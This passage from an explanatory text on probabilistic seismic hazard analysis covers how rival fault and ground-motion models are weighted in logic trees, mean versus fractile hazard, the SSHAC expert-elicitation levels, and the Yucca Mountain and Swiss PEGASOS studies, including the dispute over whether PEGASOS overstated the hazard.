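Under the 1997 target, the team would weight the model by the share of informed specialists who accept it, so if one in a hundred does, the weight is 1%. Under the current target, the team asks whether the model survives challenge. If a layer of sediment 10,000 years old lies unbroken across the fault, the team can exclude the model and record why, since the model implies that about twenty ruptures should have cut through that layer. If critics say only that the idea is unfamiliar, or that one trench is not much evidence, the model should stay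 in, because scarce data can justify a low weight but do not refute the model.

How low to set the weight is a matter of judgement, and the biases that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists can raise or lower it. People overestimate the likelihood of an event that comes with a good story, which favours the geologist's model. They also prefer what they know, which favours the established models. Whether to include the geologist's model at all matters a great deal here, because even a weight of 1% doubles the mean.

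The model's large effect is a good reason to investigate it further, but not to accept or reject it. In the Illinois example, Budnitz and colleagues suggest that the sponsor could pay for workshops on the prehistoric earthquakes alone and treat the other issues more simply. At the nuclear site, digging a few more trenches might settle the question when further discussion could not.

A minority model that lowers the hazard has much less effect on the mean. If the geologist's model gave a frequency of 1 in 10 million, a weight of 5% would reduce the mean by only about 5%. The committee advises against spending time on a dispute that barely changes the answer. For high estimates, it warns that one indefensible view, if given equal weight, can dominate the result so much that even the expert who holds it doesn't consider the result representative of the field. The team can calculate the hazard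 with and without the disputed model to show how much its decision changes the result.

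## How are rival models weighted and combined?

Once a team has decided which models are defensible, it has to use its judgement to give each one a weight, then use the weights to calculate a combined result.

### Mean hazard and fractile curves

Each path through a logic tree has its own hazard curve. The mean hazard is the weighted sum of these curves at each strength of shaking:

λ̄(a) = w₁λ₁(a) + w₂λ₂(a) + … + wₙλₙ(a)

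Here a is a strength of shaking, λᵢ(a) is the annual frequency of shaking stronger than a that path i predicts, and wᵢ is the weight of path i. The weights add up to 1. Each path's weight is the product of the weights of the branches along it. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, built a small tree for the Italian cities of Cosenza and Bologna, with five models of earthquake rates and three ground-motion formulas. One rate model had a weight of 0.3 and one formula a weight of 0.5, so the path through both had a weight of 0.15.

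Suppose a team wants to know how often shaking at a site will exceed some damaging level. The team keeps three models of a nearby fault. In Model A, the fault is inactive, and only scattered earthquakes elsewhere matter. In Model B, the fault breaks in short segments, and in Model C, it breaks along its whole length.

| Model | Weight | Annual frequency | Weight × frequency | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
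| A | 0.4 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000004 | 2% |
| B | 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00005 | 20% |
| C | 0.1 | 1 in 500 | 0.0002 | 79% |

The mean is the total of the fourth column, 0.000254 a year, or about 1 in 3,900. Model C supplies 79% of it, although the team has the least faith in that model. If the team removed Model C and rescaled the other two weights to add up to 1, the mean would fall by more than three quarters, to 0.00006.

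The median is much less sensitive to Model C than the mean is. To find the median, the analyst lists the frequencies from lowest to highest and adds up their weights until the total reaches one half. The total is 0.4 after Model A and 0.9 after Model B, so the median is Model B's frequency, 1 in 10,000. Stopping at other totals gives other percentiles, which seismologists call fractiles. The 85th percentile here is also 1 in 10,000, and the 95th is 1 in 500. The mean is higher than the frequencies from Models A and B, which together carry nine tenths of the weight.

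Repeating this at every strength of shaking and joining the points gives a fractile curve. The curve may not match any single model, because one model can predict the most frequent moderate shaking and another the most frequent severe shaking. An analyst can also fix the frequency and compare the strengths of shaking that the models predict. Both methods give the same fractile curves, because every hazard curve slopes downward, but averaging the strengths gives a different curve from averaging the frequencies.

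### Which summary should a decision use?

The argument for the mean comes from decision theory. An owner who wants to minimise expected losses needs only the mean frequency. If exceeding the damaging level would cost the owner $1 billion, then after weighting, Model A adds $4,000 a year to the expected loss, Model B adds $50,000 and Model C adds $200,000. The total of $254,000 a year is the mean frequency multiplied by the cost.

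Budnitz and colleagues accept that formal decision theory uses an average of this kind, but like Field they warn against reporting it alone when epistemic uncertainty is large. In one of their examples, there is a 40% chance that an event's annual rate is 1 in 100 and a 60% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The probability of fifty years without the event is 61% under the first rate and 95% under the second, and the weighted average is 81%. Someone given only the average would not know that better information could raise or lower it substantially.

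A rule based on the median can instead miss a large change in one model's estimate. In the three-model example, the median would stay at 1 in 10,000 even if Model C's frequency were ten times as high, while the mean would rise about eightfold. The committee left each study's sponsor to decide with the project team whether the mean or the median mattered more.

### Sensitivity analysis

The choice of summary also determines which disputes deserve the team's time. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input, recalculates the hazard and compares the results. The table shows this comparison for the three models.

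| Change | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000254 | 0.0001 |
| Move 0.11 of weight from B to A | 0.000244 | 0.00001 |
| Move 0.05 of weight from B to C | 0.000349 | 0.0001 |
| Double Model A's frequency | 0.000258 | 0.0001 |
| Halve Model C's frequency | 0.000154 | 0.0001 |

If the sponsor uses the mean, the team should concentrate on Model C, because moving 0.05 of the weight to it raises the mean by more than a third. Moving 0.11 of the weight from Model B to Model A changes the mean by only 4%, even though the dispute behind that move, whether the fault is active at all, sounds more fundamental. But the same move reduces the median tenfold, because it takes Model A's weight past one half. Jumps this large are less likely in a tree with hundreds of paths, because the results usually lie closer together.

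Analysts can run similar tests on one part of the hazard model before they calculate the hazard. In *Composite ground-motion models and logic trees*, Scherbaum, Bommer and colleagues merged the branches of a ground-motion tree for central Europe into one composite model. They used its fractiles to examine how uncertain the tree's predictions were and which choices affected them.

Budnitz and colleagues want experts to see sensitivity results and the calculated hazard before they finalise their assessments. Otherwise, experts may supply numbers whose consequences they would reject, as Livermore's experts did with *a* and *b*. Where a reactor's design limit is at stake, this recommendation conflicts with the agency's later advice to show experts only relative values.

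### What a weight means

The arithmetic is the same whatever the weights represent, but what they represent affects what the result means. OpenQuake's *Logic trees*, part of the documentation for a widely used hazard program, describes an intense debate since 2005 about how to interpret the weights.

On the simplest reading, a weight is the probability that a model is right. The mean hazard then follows from the law of total probability:

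P(E) = P(E | H₁)P(H₁) + P(E | H₂)P(H₂) + … + P(E | Hₙ)P(Hₙ)

E is the event that shaking exceeds the chosen level, and Hᵢ is the hypothesis that model i is right. The formula requires exactly one of these hypotheses to be true. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, question whether logic trees can meet this requirement in practice.

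The three models of the fault do not cover every possibility, since the fault might sometimes break in segments and sometimes along its whole length. Other models overlap, such as ground-motion formulas developed from many of the same recordings, and overlap can distort the mean. If the team gave Models A, B and C equal weights, the mean would be about 0.0007. Adding a near copy of Model C and weighting all four equally would raise the mean to about 0.001, even though nobody had learned anything new about the fault. Marzocchi and colleagues therefore want weights to account for overlap between models as well as confidence in each.

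Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that the rules of probability are an obstacle only for someone who thinks a branch represents a model as "true". A weight can instead be the probability that a model is the one the analyst should use, an interpretation that Marzocchi and colleagues trace to a 2011 paper by Frank Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn. Barring ties, one model on any list must be the best, so the weights can be probabilities again. But this weakens the link between the weights and the hazard, because Model C could be the best of the three and still be wrong about the frequency of damaging shaking. Its weight is the probability that it is the best model, not the probability that the true frequency is 1 in 500.

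A weight can also be a degree of merit, or a rating of how well a model performs. Budnitz and colleagues allow for something similar when they write that weights can, under certain assumptions, reflect the relative accuracy of approximate models. Merit ratings suit overlapping models, because more than one can be good. But merit alone does not justify multiplying each model's frequency by its weight to calculate the mean. A geologist might judge Model B five times as good as Model C without thinking its frequency is five times as likely to be correct.

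### Is the mean hazard the true hazard?

Marzocchi and colleagues object to treating the mean as the hazard itself, and illustrate why with biased coins. Tim has two coins, which land heads 40% and 30% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy at random before every toss, and then one of his coins at random, about 54% of tosses will be heads in the long run. If the same unknown coin is used for every toss, the average of the possibilities is still 54%, but the long-run share of heads will be 30, 40, 70 or 80%.

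A nuclear site resembles the second case. Its faults do not switch from one model to another each year, so the mean hazard will almost never equal the true frequency. Marzocchi and colleagues conclude that fractiles describe the uncertainty better, because they show where the true frequency probably lies. Supporters of the mean can reply that 54% is the right probability for betting on the next toss in both cases, and that a decision about a plant resembles a bet. Analysts can therefore use the mean for decisions without mistaking it for a long-run frequency.

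The distinction matters more when someone tests a hazard model against observations. If Model B were right, a long enough record would show about one exceedance every 10,000 years. That rate would contradict the mean of 1 in 3,900, even though the team had given Model B the largest weight. Marzocchi and colleagues warn that tests based only on the mean can reject reliable models.

Their alternative, ensemble modelling, treats the branches as a sample of the models that experts could reasonably hold. The analyst uses the sample to infer a continuous distribution for the true frequency, much as a pollster infers the views of a population. A branch's weight then has no specific probabilistic meaning. They calculate that the range from the lowest to the highest result of fifteen branches has only about an 87% chance of containing the true value. By the same reasoning, the range from three equally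 weighted models would have a 50% chance. Both figures depend on the models being like independent draws from a wider population, which is an optimistic assumption when the modellers share data and training.

Marzocchi and colleagues usually fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and choose its two parameters to match the weighted mean and variance of the branches. They tried this on 7,200 results from a logic tree for California. It worked very well for Los Angeles but badly for Redding, where the results formed two clusters. Analysts who trust the models can fit a curve with two peaks, while those who think the models represent only two extremes can use a Beta distribution to fill the gap between them.

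The choice of distribution is subjective, as Marzocchi and colleagues acknowledge, and it matters most when there are few models. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance as Models A, B and C has a median of about 1 in 45,000, less than a quarter of the original median. Ensemble modelling makes the assumption about missing models explicit but adds no evidence about them.

### How a Level 3 team agrees on one tree

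Budnitz and colleagues define four levels of study. The project's leaders choose between them according to how complex and contentious an issue is, how much it affects the hazard, and how much time and money they have. In a Level 1 study, a technical integrator (a person or team) weights the models after reading the literature. In a Level 2 study, the integrator also questions the scientists who developed the models. In a Level 3 study, these scientists meet to debate, but the integrator still decides the weights. In a Level 4 study, each expert on a panel evaluates the models, and a facilitator combines their assessments.

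The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission organises a Level 3 study around three workshops. The first covers the important issues and the available data, and the second covers rival models and methods. Proponent experts argue for particular models, and resource experts explain data they know well, such as their own maps of local faults. Members of the technical integration team act as evaluator experts, who must consider every model impartially. They build the logic tree in working meetings and receive feedback on a preliminary version at the third workshop.

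The team does not have to use a formula to set its weights. Suppose three members initially want to give Model C weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. Every member has to be willing to defend the whole distribution, so they need to find out why they differ before they settle on a weight, rather than just averaging the three to 0.15. The member who proposed 0.3 might be relying on evidence the others have not seen, or might have counted the same evidence twice. The discussion could end at any of the three weights, or at another one.

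Budnitz and colleagues also rule out a study in which an analyst merely collects inputs from papers or experts and takes no responsibility for combining them, a principle they call ownership. If the combination is controversial, they advise the team to go back to the scientists who argued for the competing models. These scientists do not have to agree with the weights, but the result is more credible if they accept how the team reached them.

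### How a Level 4 facilitator combines several experts

In a Level 4 study, each expert or team of experts prepares a separate assessment, and the technical facilitator integrator combines them. Budnitz and colleagues doubt that one person could have all the skills for this role, and expect a group of two or three who together know the earth science, the hazard calculation and the methods for eliciting probabilities. The group interviews the experts individually, shows everyone's answers to the whole panel, and lets the experts revise their own.

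Suppose that three experts assess the models of the fault:

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Mean annual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.000150 |
| Expert 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.000254 |
| Expert 3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.000358 |
| Equal weights | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.000254 |

If the facilitator weights the experts equally, each model's combined weight is the average of its column. In this simple tree, averaging the experts' mean frequencies gives the same result as using the combined weights.

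When a tree has several forks, averaging the experts' weights separately at each fork can give weight to combinations that no expert believes. Suppose one expert believes in long ruptures and strong shaking, and another in short ruptures and weak shaking. Averaging at each fork would give a quarter of the total weight to long ruptures with weak shaking. The facilitator can avoid this by keeping each expert's tree whole and averaging the results.

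Budnitz and colleagues give the facilitator an order of preference. Ideally, the experts agree on one composite distribution. If they do not, the facilitator should try to combine their assessments with equal weights, then with unequal weights, and as a last resort without fixed weights. The committee expected that a well-run discussion would usually allow one of the first two options.

### When equal weights are appropriate

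With equal weights, the facilitator doesn't have to judge which expert is best or how much better that expert is. Budnitz and colleagues note that a choice of best expert would be hard to defend before a regulator. But they criticise earlier studies for deciding on equal weights in advance, without checking whether the conditions for them held.

Three conditions apply. The experts must be equally credible. They must be either independent, which the committee considers virtually impossible, or equally dependent on one another's data and models. The panel must also be an unbiased sample of the wider community. The workshops help meet the second condition by exposing every expert to the same data and models, and careful selection helps with the other two.

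An expert who insists on using only one model breaks the third condition. The committee imagines adding n − 1 experts to a panel of n, who repeat the views of everyone except this expert. This expert's view then has a weight of 1/(2n − 1), while each of the others has 2/(2n − 1). On a panel of three, its weight falls from a third to a fifth.

If Expert 3 in the table above put all the weight on Model C, equal weighting would give a mean frequency of 0.0008. The committee's adjustment would reduce it to about 0.00056. This large reduction depends on a guess about what scientists outside the room think. The facilitator should therefore ask whether Expert 3's assessment represents the community, and let Expert 3 make the case that it does to the other experts and the peer reviewers. Because the current target is defensible interpretations, the strength of the evidence for Model C matters more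 than how many scientists prefer it.

The facilitator may sometimes remove an expert, which reduces that expert's weight to zero. The organisers of a hazard study for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, set out possible grounds for removal in advance, including refusing to evaluate all credible models, failing to do the necessary work and being hostile to other participants. None of the grounds concerned the size of an expert's hazard estimate. Agreeing on such rules before anyone sees the results makes it harder to remove an expert for giving an unwelcome answer.

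### Combining views without fixed weights

A fixed weight can be too crude when a piece of evidence matters only for some values. Budnitz and colleagues describe two experts who give different probability distributions for the same quantity. One finds a piece of evidence convincing, and the other thinks it irrelevant. After hearing both, the facilitator concludes that the evidence is probably irrelevant to very low values but might matter for moderate ones. An equally weighted average would not reflect this, so the facilitator draws a new curve that does, shows it to both experts, and revises it if their responses are persuasive.

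This makes better use of the experts' reasons but gives the facilitator much more power, which was the National Research Council panel's worry about a "super expert". The committee asks the facilitator to publish the original curves and arguments with the new curve, so that others can judge the new one. The committee still prefers explicit weights where feasible, because they make different assessments easier to compare and tend to discourage extreme views that an expert cannot defend.

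A mathematical formula would limit the facilitator's discretion, but someone would have to choose the formula. One alternative to the weighted sum is the logarithmic pool, which in effect averages the logarithms of small probabilities. With the same three models and weights, it gives a frequency of about 0.000054, nearly five times lower than the mean. Budnitz and colleagues like formulas because they are transparent and their assumptions are easy to test, but consider them too simple to include every important factor. They recommend using formulas to check the facilitator's judgement. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009), which drew on workshops with about forty scientists and engineers, likewise treats interaction between experts as the essential element of the process.

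The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a formula that weights experts by their answers to test questions, which the analyst can already answer but the experts cannot. Experts earn more weight if their stated ranges are narrow and contain the right answers about as often as they claim. Budnitz and colleagues drew on Cooke's work but did not make scoring part of their process. Their general doubts about formulas apply to it, as does their wish to avoid ranking experts, because they wanted to represent a community rather than find its best forecasters. Cooke and other supporters of scoring reply that experts with equally good reputations can differ greatly in how reliable their stated ranges are, and that equal weights ignore this. Scoring also provides an empirical check that discussion alone does not. The main difficulty for seismic hazard is that the test questions must have known answers,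 so they cannot cover the very rare shaking that matters most. An expert who is good at estimating the rate of small earthquakes may not be equally good at estimating the largest one a fault can produce.

### What a documented weight looks like

The Italian example by Marzocchi and colleagues shows how little a list of weights reveals by itself:

| Model of earthquake rates | Weight | Ground-motion formula | Weight |
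|---|---|---|---|
| Akinci | 0.3 | Cauzzi and Faccioli | 0.5 |
| Faenza and Marzocchi | 0.1 | Bindi and colleagues | 0.3 |
| Gulia and colleagues | 0.3 | Akkar and Bommer | 0.2 |
| MPS Working Group | 0.1 | | |
| Zechar and Jordan | 0.2 | | |

A reader can multiply these numbers to reproduce the weights of all fifteen paths, but the table does not include a reason for giving Akinci's model three times the weight of the MPS Working Group's. Marzocchi and colleagues state that they chose the weights arbitrarily, which is acceptable in a demonstration of a method. In a study for a real site, a reviewer could not tell from the same table whether the weights were considered judgements or guesses.

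A useful record also contains the criteria for judging the models, the evidence, the effect of other weights and the reason for the final choice. For Model C in the invented example, it might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Agreement with dated prehistoric earthquakes and with the mapped shape of the fault |
| Evidence for | The fault is continuous on the surface, with no gap that would obviously stop a rupture |
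| Evidence against | Two trenches at opposite ends of the fault show earthquakes with different dates |
| Sensitivity | The mean is 0.00016 with a weight of 0.05, 0.00025 with 0.1 and 0.00045 with 0.2 |
| Reason for a weight of 0.1 | The dates favour separate ruptures, but their margins of error overlap, so the team cannot exclude a single long one |

The sensitivity figures hold the weights on Models A and B at a ratio of 4 to 5. In these figures, the choice between 0.05 and 0.2 changes the mean almost threefold, so the dates from the trenches deserve close attention. A reviewer can dispute a specific claim, for example by arguing that the margins of error are smaller than the team thought. Evidence of this kind cannot determine a weight precisely enough to prove that 0.1 is better than 0.08 or 0.12. But if someone later digs a third trench, a new team can use the record to see which judgement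 the result affects and how much the hazard estimate could change.

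## What happened when the process was used on real sites?

The first two Level 4 studies of earthquake hazard, the most elaborate kind, covered Switzerland's four nuclear plant sites and Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where DOE planned a permanent repository for highly radioactive waste. Both produced numbers that alarmed some of the people who had to use them. Later American studies kept the basic method, but organisations that might once have paid for rival studies shared the cost of a single one.

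### Volcanoes at Yucca Mountain

DOE had to assess how the repository would perform over 10,000 years, including the chance that volcanic activity would disrupt it. In a study completed in 1996, ten experts estimated that chance. According to the NRC, the organisers chose them from 70 candidates, gave them the results of 15 years of geological research and took them on two field trips. Each expert modelled where and how often volcanic events might occur, using evidence from the site and from similar volcanic fields. The organisers encouraged the experts to argue openly in front of observers from the NRC and from federal, state and local oversight groups.

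The NRC was meanwhile writing NUREG-1563 (1996), its guidance on expert elicitation in the nuclear waste programme. NUREG-1563 gives conditions that can justify an elicitation: researchers cannot reasonably obtain the data, the uncertainty is large enough to matter to a demonstration of compliance, or several models fit the same data. It also sets out nine steps, from defining the objectives to documenting the result. The steps closely resemble the SSHAC process, but they aren't an independent endorsement of it, because the NRC staff who wrote NUREG-1563 observed the volcanic study and were in contact with the committee.

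Following this guidance, DOE ran five more elicitations by 1998, on questions such as how much water would seep down to the waste and how fast the containers would corrode. Each took about a year, compared with two and a half years for the volcanic study. DOE saved time by limiting each panel to four or five experts and asking only the questions that its safety assessment needed answered.

DOE completed a second volcanic study in 2008. The NRC had been concerned that new data might significantly change the 1996 estimate. DOE's calculations indicated that the data would not, but after negotiations it agreed to start again rather than adjust the old result. The study took more than three years. At the experts' request, DOE drilled boreholes to investigate magnetic anomalies near the surface, which can indicate buried volcanic rock. The new distribution had much the same center, body and range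 as the old one, and the mean risk calculated for the repository barely changed. The procedure therefore produced similar results twice, though six of the eight experts had served on both panels.

### The 1998 earthquake study

The Yucca Mountain earthquake study began in 1994, before the SSHAC guidelines existed, but some of its staff also worked with the committee and knew the drafts. Six teams of three experts assessed the faults and the rates of earthquakes, and seven other experts assessed ground motion. The teams had evidence from more than 50 trenches. The ground-motion experts used earthquake recordings from around the world, computer simulations, and recordings of nuclear explosions at the neighbouring test site. To keep the roles distinct, the organisers issued hats labelled "evaluator", "proponent" and "TFI", for technical facilitator integrator. A panel of four reviewers commented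 throughout.

The study's main purpose was to provide design values. Stepp, Wong and colleagues (2001), in *Probabilistic seismic hazard analyses for ground motions and fault displacement at Yucca Mountain*, give the design frequencies for shaking as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. But the safety assessment covered 10,000 years. Over that period, even an event with a frequency of 1 in 100 million a year has a chance of about 1 in 10,000. Analysts therefore extended the hazard curves to much lower frequencies than the experts had been considering. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2006), in *Report of the Workshop on Extreme Ground Motions at Yucca Mountain*, give the results:

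| Mean annual frequency | Peak acceleration | Peak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 g | 3.5 m/s |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 g | 7 m/s |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 g | 13 m/s |

No earthquake recording had shown such values. One of the largest velocities on record was 2.6 m/s, from the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake. The seismologist Art McGarr, who advised a federal review board on the problem, argued from earthquake records and laboratory experiments that the worst case at the site was about 2 m/s. Some qualified seismologists considered the calculated values "physically unrealizable", and engineers found it exceptionally difficult to design tunnels for them.

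### How reasonable inputs gave unrealistic shaking

The ground-motion experts had given typical values for a range of magnitudes and distances, the scatter around those values, and their uncertainty about both. None had predicted 11 g for any particular earthquake. The experts assumed that the scatter was log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the shaking follows a bell curve. This distribution has no upper limit, so it can give any value if analysts consider shaking that is rare enough.

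Uncertainty about the typical value makes the problem worse. Suppose an expert thinks a nearby earthquake would typically produce 0.5 g, with a scatter whose standard deviation is 0.6 in the natural logarithm. If the expert's uncertainty about the typical value has a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or 0.78. The table shows the chance that the earthquake exceeds each of three levels of shaking.

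| Shaking | Typical value certain | Typical value uncertain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 12% | 19% | 1.5 times |
| 3 g | 0.14% | 1.1% | 8 times |
| 6 g | 0.0017% | 0.073% | about 40 times |

The expert's uncertainty makes a modest difference at 1 g but dominates the result at 6 g. Gabriel Toro, who reanalysed the hazard for the workshop, found a similar pattern in the real study. At an annual frequency of 1 in 10,000, the scatter mattered more than the experts' uncertainty, but at 1 in 100 million both contributed significantly. Toro also found that cutting off the scatter at three standard deviations would have had little effect on the hazard at the lowest frequency. In the invented example, the same cutoff would remove only about 30% of the chance of exceeding 6 g, because the typical value might still be much higher than the expert thinks.

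One of the seven ground-motion experts, Anderson, had an especially large effect. Late in the project, Anderson greatly increased the stated uncertainty for earthquakes close to the site, for two reasons. All the models might be wrong, which could mean stronger or weaker shaking, and they seemed inconsistent with the area's precariously balanced rocks, which strong shaking would have toppled. The rocks were evidence only for weaker shaking. But Anderson, like the other experts, used a symmetric distribution, so this evidence also raised the probability of very strong shaking.

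Anderson was one of seven experts, but Anderson's estimates accounted for about half the mean frequency of exceeding 3 g. If the experts had equal weight, leaving Anderson out would have reduced that frequency by about 40%. The acceleration with a 1 in a million chance of being exceeded each year would then have fallen from 3 g to roughly 2.5 g, which is still extraordinary. Hanks and colleagues also conclude that Anderson was not the only cause of the high accelerations.

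The more general fault was in the feedback to the experts, who had concentrated on the hazard at 1 in 10,000 a year and didn't know what their models implied at much lower frequencies. Nobody had expected physical limits to matter, so the experts had not considered any.

### Looking for an upper limit

Some people on the Yucca Mountain project argued that the extreme values needed no explanation as long as the repository still met its radiation standard when the safety assessment included them. Leon Reiter, of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, the federal body that reviewed DOE's work, disagreed. He argued that unrealistic shaking could distort engineers' understanding of how the repository would behave, add unreasonable costs and undermine scientific confidence in the project. The values would also be harder to reduce later if that became necessary. The board advised DOE to set a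 bound based on physical principles, but recognised that this would be difficult.

At a 2004 workshop, scientists discussed two kinds of evidence. A physical limit is a level of shaking that can never be reached, for example because the rock would break first and absorb the energy. An unexceeded ground motion is a level that has not been reached at a particular place since some geological feature formed. The second is easier to establish, but it doesn't rule out stronger shaking in the future.

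The best evidence at Yucca Mountain came from layers of volcanic rock full of small cavities. Calculations indicated that shaking of about 2 m/s would visibly damage these layers, yet they had remained undamaged for more than 10 million years. Hanks and colleagues were convinced that shaking of 3.5 m/s had not passed through them in that time. If such shaking occurred once in a million years on average, as the 1998 study implied, ten occurrences would be expected in 10 million years, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 22,000 under the usual Poisson assumption. The rock is therefore strong evidence against that estimate, provided earthquakes occurred at a similar rate throughout. It is much weaker evidence about rarer shaking, because a level of shaking that occurs once in 10 million years on average has a 37% chance of not occurring in that time.

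Hanks and colleagues proposed using such evidence to reject branches that conflicted with it or give them less weight. They agreed with the prevailing view that nobody should reopen the 1998 study without a solid technical reason, and thought a meaningful physical limit would be one. DOE included the results of the earthquake study and the first volcanic study in its licence application to the NRC. But the NRC never licensed the repository to operate, so no working facility has depended on the results.

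### Why the hazard rose in Switzerland

In 1999 the Swiss nuclear regulator, then called HSK, asked the operators of the plants at Beznau, Gösgen, Leibstadt and Mühleberg for a Level 4 study. The operators paid for it and hired Nagra, the Swiss cooperative for radioactive waste disposal, to manage it. The study is known by its German acronym, PEGASOS. Its final report is *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites (PEGASOS Project)* (Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2004).

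Four teams of three experts studied the sources of earthquakes, five experts studied ground motion on rock, and four studied how the ground at each plant would alter the shaking. *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants* (Renault, 2014) counts 13 workshops and 17 elicitation meetings. The organisers tried to avoid a repeat of Yucca Mountain. The ground-motion experts had to set upper limits, and they expressed their uncertainty by weighting specific models instead of drawing a symmetric curve around a best estimate, so every model in the tree had a technical basis.

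At a mean annual frequency of 1 in 10,000, peak acceleration on rock at the four sites was 0.23 to 0.27 g. This was similar to values for parts of the eastern United States with comparable earthquake activity, but the uncertainty was larger than usual for that region. At this level of shaking, the 85th percentile of the annual frequency was about 20 times the 15th, compared with 5 to 10 times in the central and eastern United States and 30 times at Yucca Mountain.

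Most of this uncertainty came from the experts not knowing whether large earthquakes in Switzerland would produce relatively weak shaking, as small ones do. The uncertainty each expert expressed was greater than the differences between experts. Abrahamson and colleagues took this as a sign that the experts had considered the views of the wider field and not just their own. It could also mean that the experts all gave generously wide ranges.

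The mean hazard was higher than in the plants' earlier studies, and the project's staff investigated why. They reproduced a 1984 study of Beznau by the consultancy Basler & Hofmann. Its logic tree had 36 paths, but the calculation along each path used only the typical shaking for each earthquake and omitted the scatter around it. The calculation therefore ruled out 0.4 g from an earthquake that typically produces 0.2 g, although the chance of at least 0.4 g is about 15% if the natural logarithm of the shaking has a standard deviation of 0.67.

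Basler & Hofmann had tried to allow for the scatter by treating it as epistemic. They gave half the weight to the original curves, a quarter to curves with all the shaking about 1.6 times as strong, and a quarter to curves with all of it weaker by the same factor. This widened the range but barely changed the median. They had also made an arithmetical error when removing an epistemic part of 0.2 from a total standard deviation of 0.7. They subtracted one from the other to get about 0.5, but independent uncertainties combine by their squares, so the right answer was √(0.7² − 0.2²), or 0.67.

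When the project's staff repeated the old calculation without scatter, their median values were within 10% of the originals. When they included scatter of 0.67, the median was comparable to the PEGASOS median. At Leibstadt, the corrected result was higher than the PEGASOS result. This is good evidence that the increase came mainly from correcting a mistake in the old studies, not from the SSHAC process. But it does not show that the new hazard estimate was right, since the corrected calculation and PEGASOS could both be too high.

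### Klügel's critique and the replies

Jens-Uwe Klügel, a risk analyst at the Gösgen plant, argued that the new hazard estimate was too high. Klügel (2005), in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method for assessing earthquake hazards*, claimed that logic trees and the SSHAC process could together cause an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties", leading to a significant overestimate of the hazard in areas with few earthquakes. He also reported that the preliminary PEGASOS results had failed every benchmark test in his review. He advised the Swiss nuclear industry to study the problems before deciding whether to use such results without correction.

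Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005) replied in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* that Klügel's benchmark tests were not tests but merely other hazard calculations, often with questionable assumptions, that gave various different answers. They also objected that his paper had appeared before the PEGASOS report was public, so readers could not easily judge his criticisms for themselves.

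Three members of the original committee, Budnitz, Cornell and Morris, also replied, in the three-page *Comment on J.U. Klügel's "Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method"* (2005). Klügel's *Reply to the comment* (2005) followed in the same issue of the journal. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Klügel worked for one of the plants that had paid for the study and would have to use its results. Musson's co-authors included both of the study's facilitators and four of its five ground-motion experts, and Budnitz, Cornell and Morris had helped design the process they were defending.

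Musson's group was right that a disagreement between two calculations doesn't show which is wrong, but the worry about accumulation remains. Klügel (2006) later argued that the methods could not correctly model the dependencies between large numbers of uncertain quantities. Mishandling such dependencies can be a real problem, as Livermore had found when its computer drew *a* and *b* independently.

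A similar error can occur when two groups of experts each count the same uncertainty. Suppose the standard deviation of ground-motion recordings is 0.6, of which 0.3 comes from differences between the recording sites. If the experts on local ground conditions add another 0.3 for the same differences, the total becomes √(0.6² + 0.3²), or 0.67. This double counting alone raises the chance of shaking six times as strong as the typical value from 0.14% to 0.38%.

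The NRC goes too far in considering Klügel's conclusion refuted. Renault, who worked for Swissnuclear, the Swiss operators' own organisation, later acknowledged that a better common understanding between the groups could have avoided some unnecessary uncertainty. Running the three groups in parallel had made it hard to see how they were using one another's data and models. This supports Klügel's concern that uncertainties could accumulate, but it doesn't show that they caused a large overestimate.

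The study's organisation probably made the dispute worse. HSK, rather than the project's management, hired the peer review panel and received its reports. This kept the regulator well informed, but the sponsors did not follow the work closely and had little idea how the experts were reaching their results. The NRC concluded that sponsors should observe the workshops. The sponsors' distance from the experts also had an advantage. Klügel (2016) acknowledged in *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA from the perspective of a risk analyst* that the earth scientists had worked completely independently of the sponsors.

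### What the Swiss kept and what they rebuilt

HSK accepted the PEGASOS study and recommended using it in risk analyses. The operators still spent two years reviewing it, and in 2008 Swissnuclear began the PEGASOS Refinement Project, which kept the SSHAC process and aimed to reduce the uncertainty with new data and models.

The refinement project kept the original maps and models of earthquake sources largely unchanged because the experts expected little benefit from revising them. The regulator had suggested refining the estimates of the largest possible earthquakes, but Swissnuclear found that this would barely change the mean hazard. Recalculating earthquake rates from a new national catalogue had a larger effect, lowering the mean ground motion, especially at low frequencies.

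The ground-motion experts replaced the five separate logic trees they had used in PEGASOS, one per expert, with a new shared tree that covered all their approaches. They used newer formulas from several regions and adjusted them to match recordings of small earthquakes in Switzerland. They also modeled the scatter at a single recording station, which excludes the differences between places and so helps avoid counting them twice.

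The operators paid for new measurements of the ground at the plants. The NRC had concluded from PEGASOS that expert judgement should not replace data that a project could reasonably collect. At first the measurements increased the uncertainty, because different techniques gave significantly different models of the ground. The experts' overall uncertainty about the ground's effect on shaking still fell considerably, according to Renault, mainly because they refined their models and stopped double counting. Contractors running computer programs based on one popular method also got notably different results from the same inputs, and the project never fully explained why.

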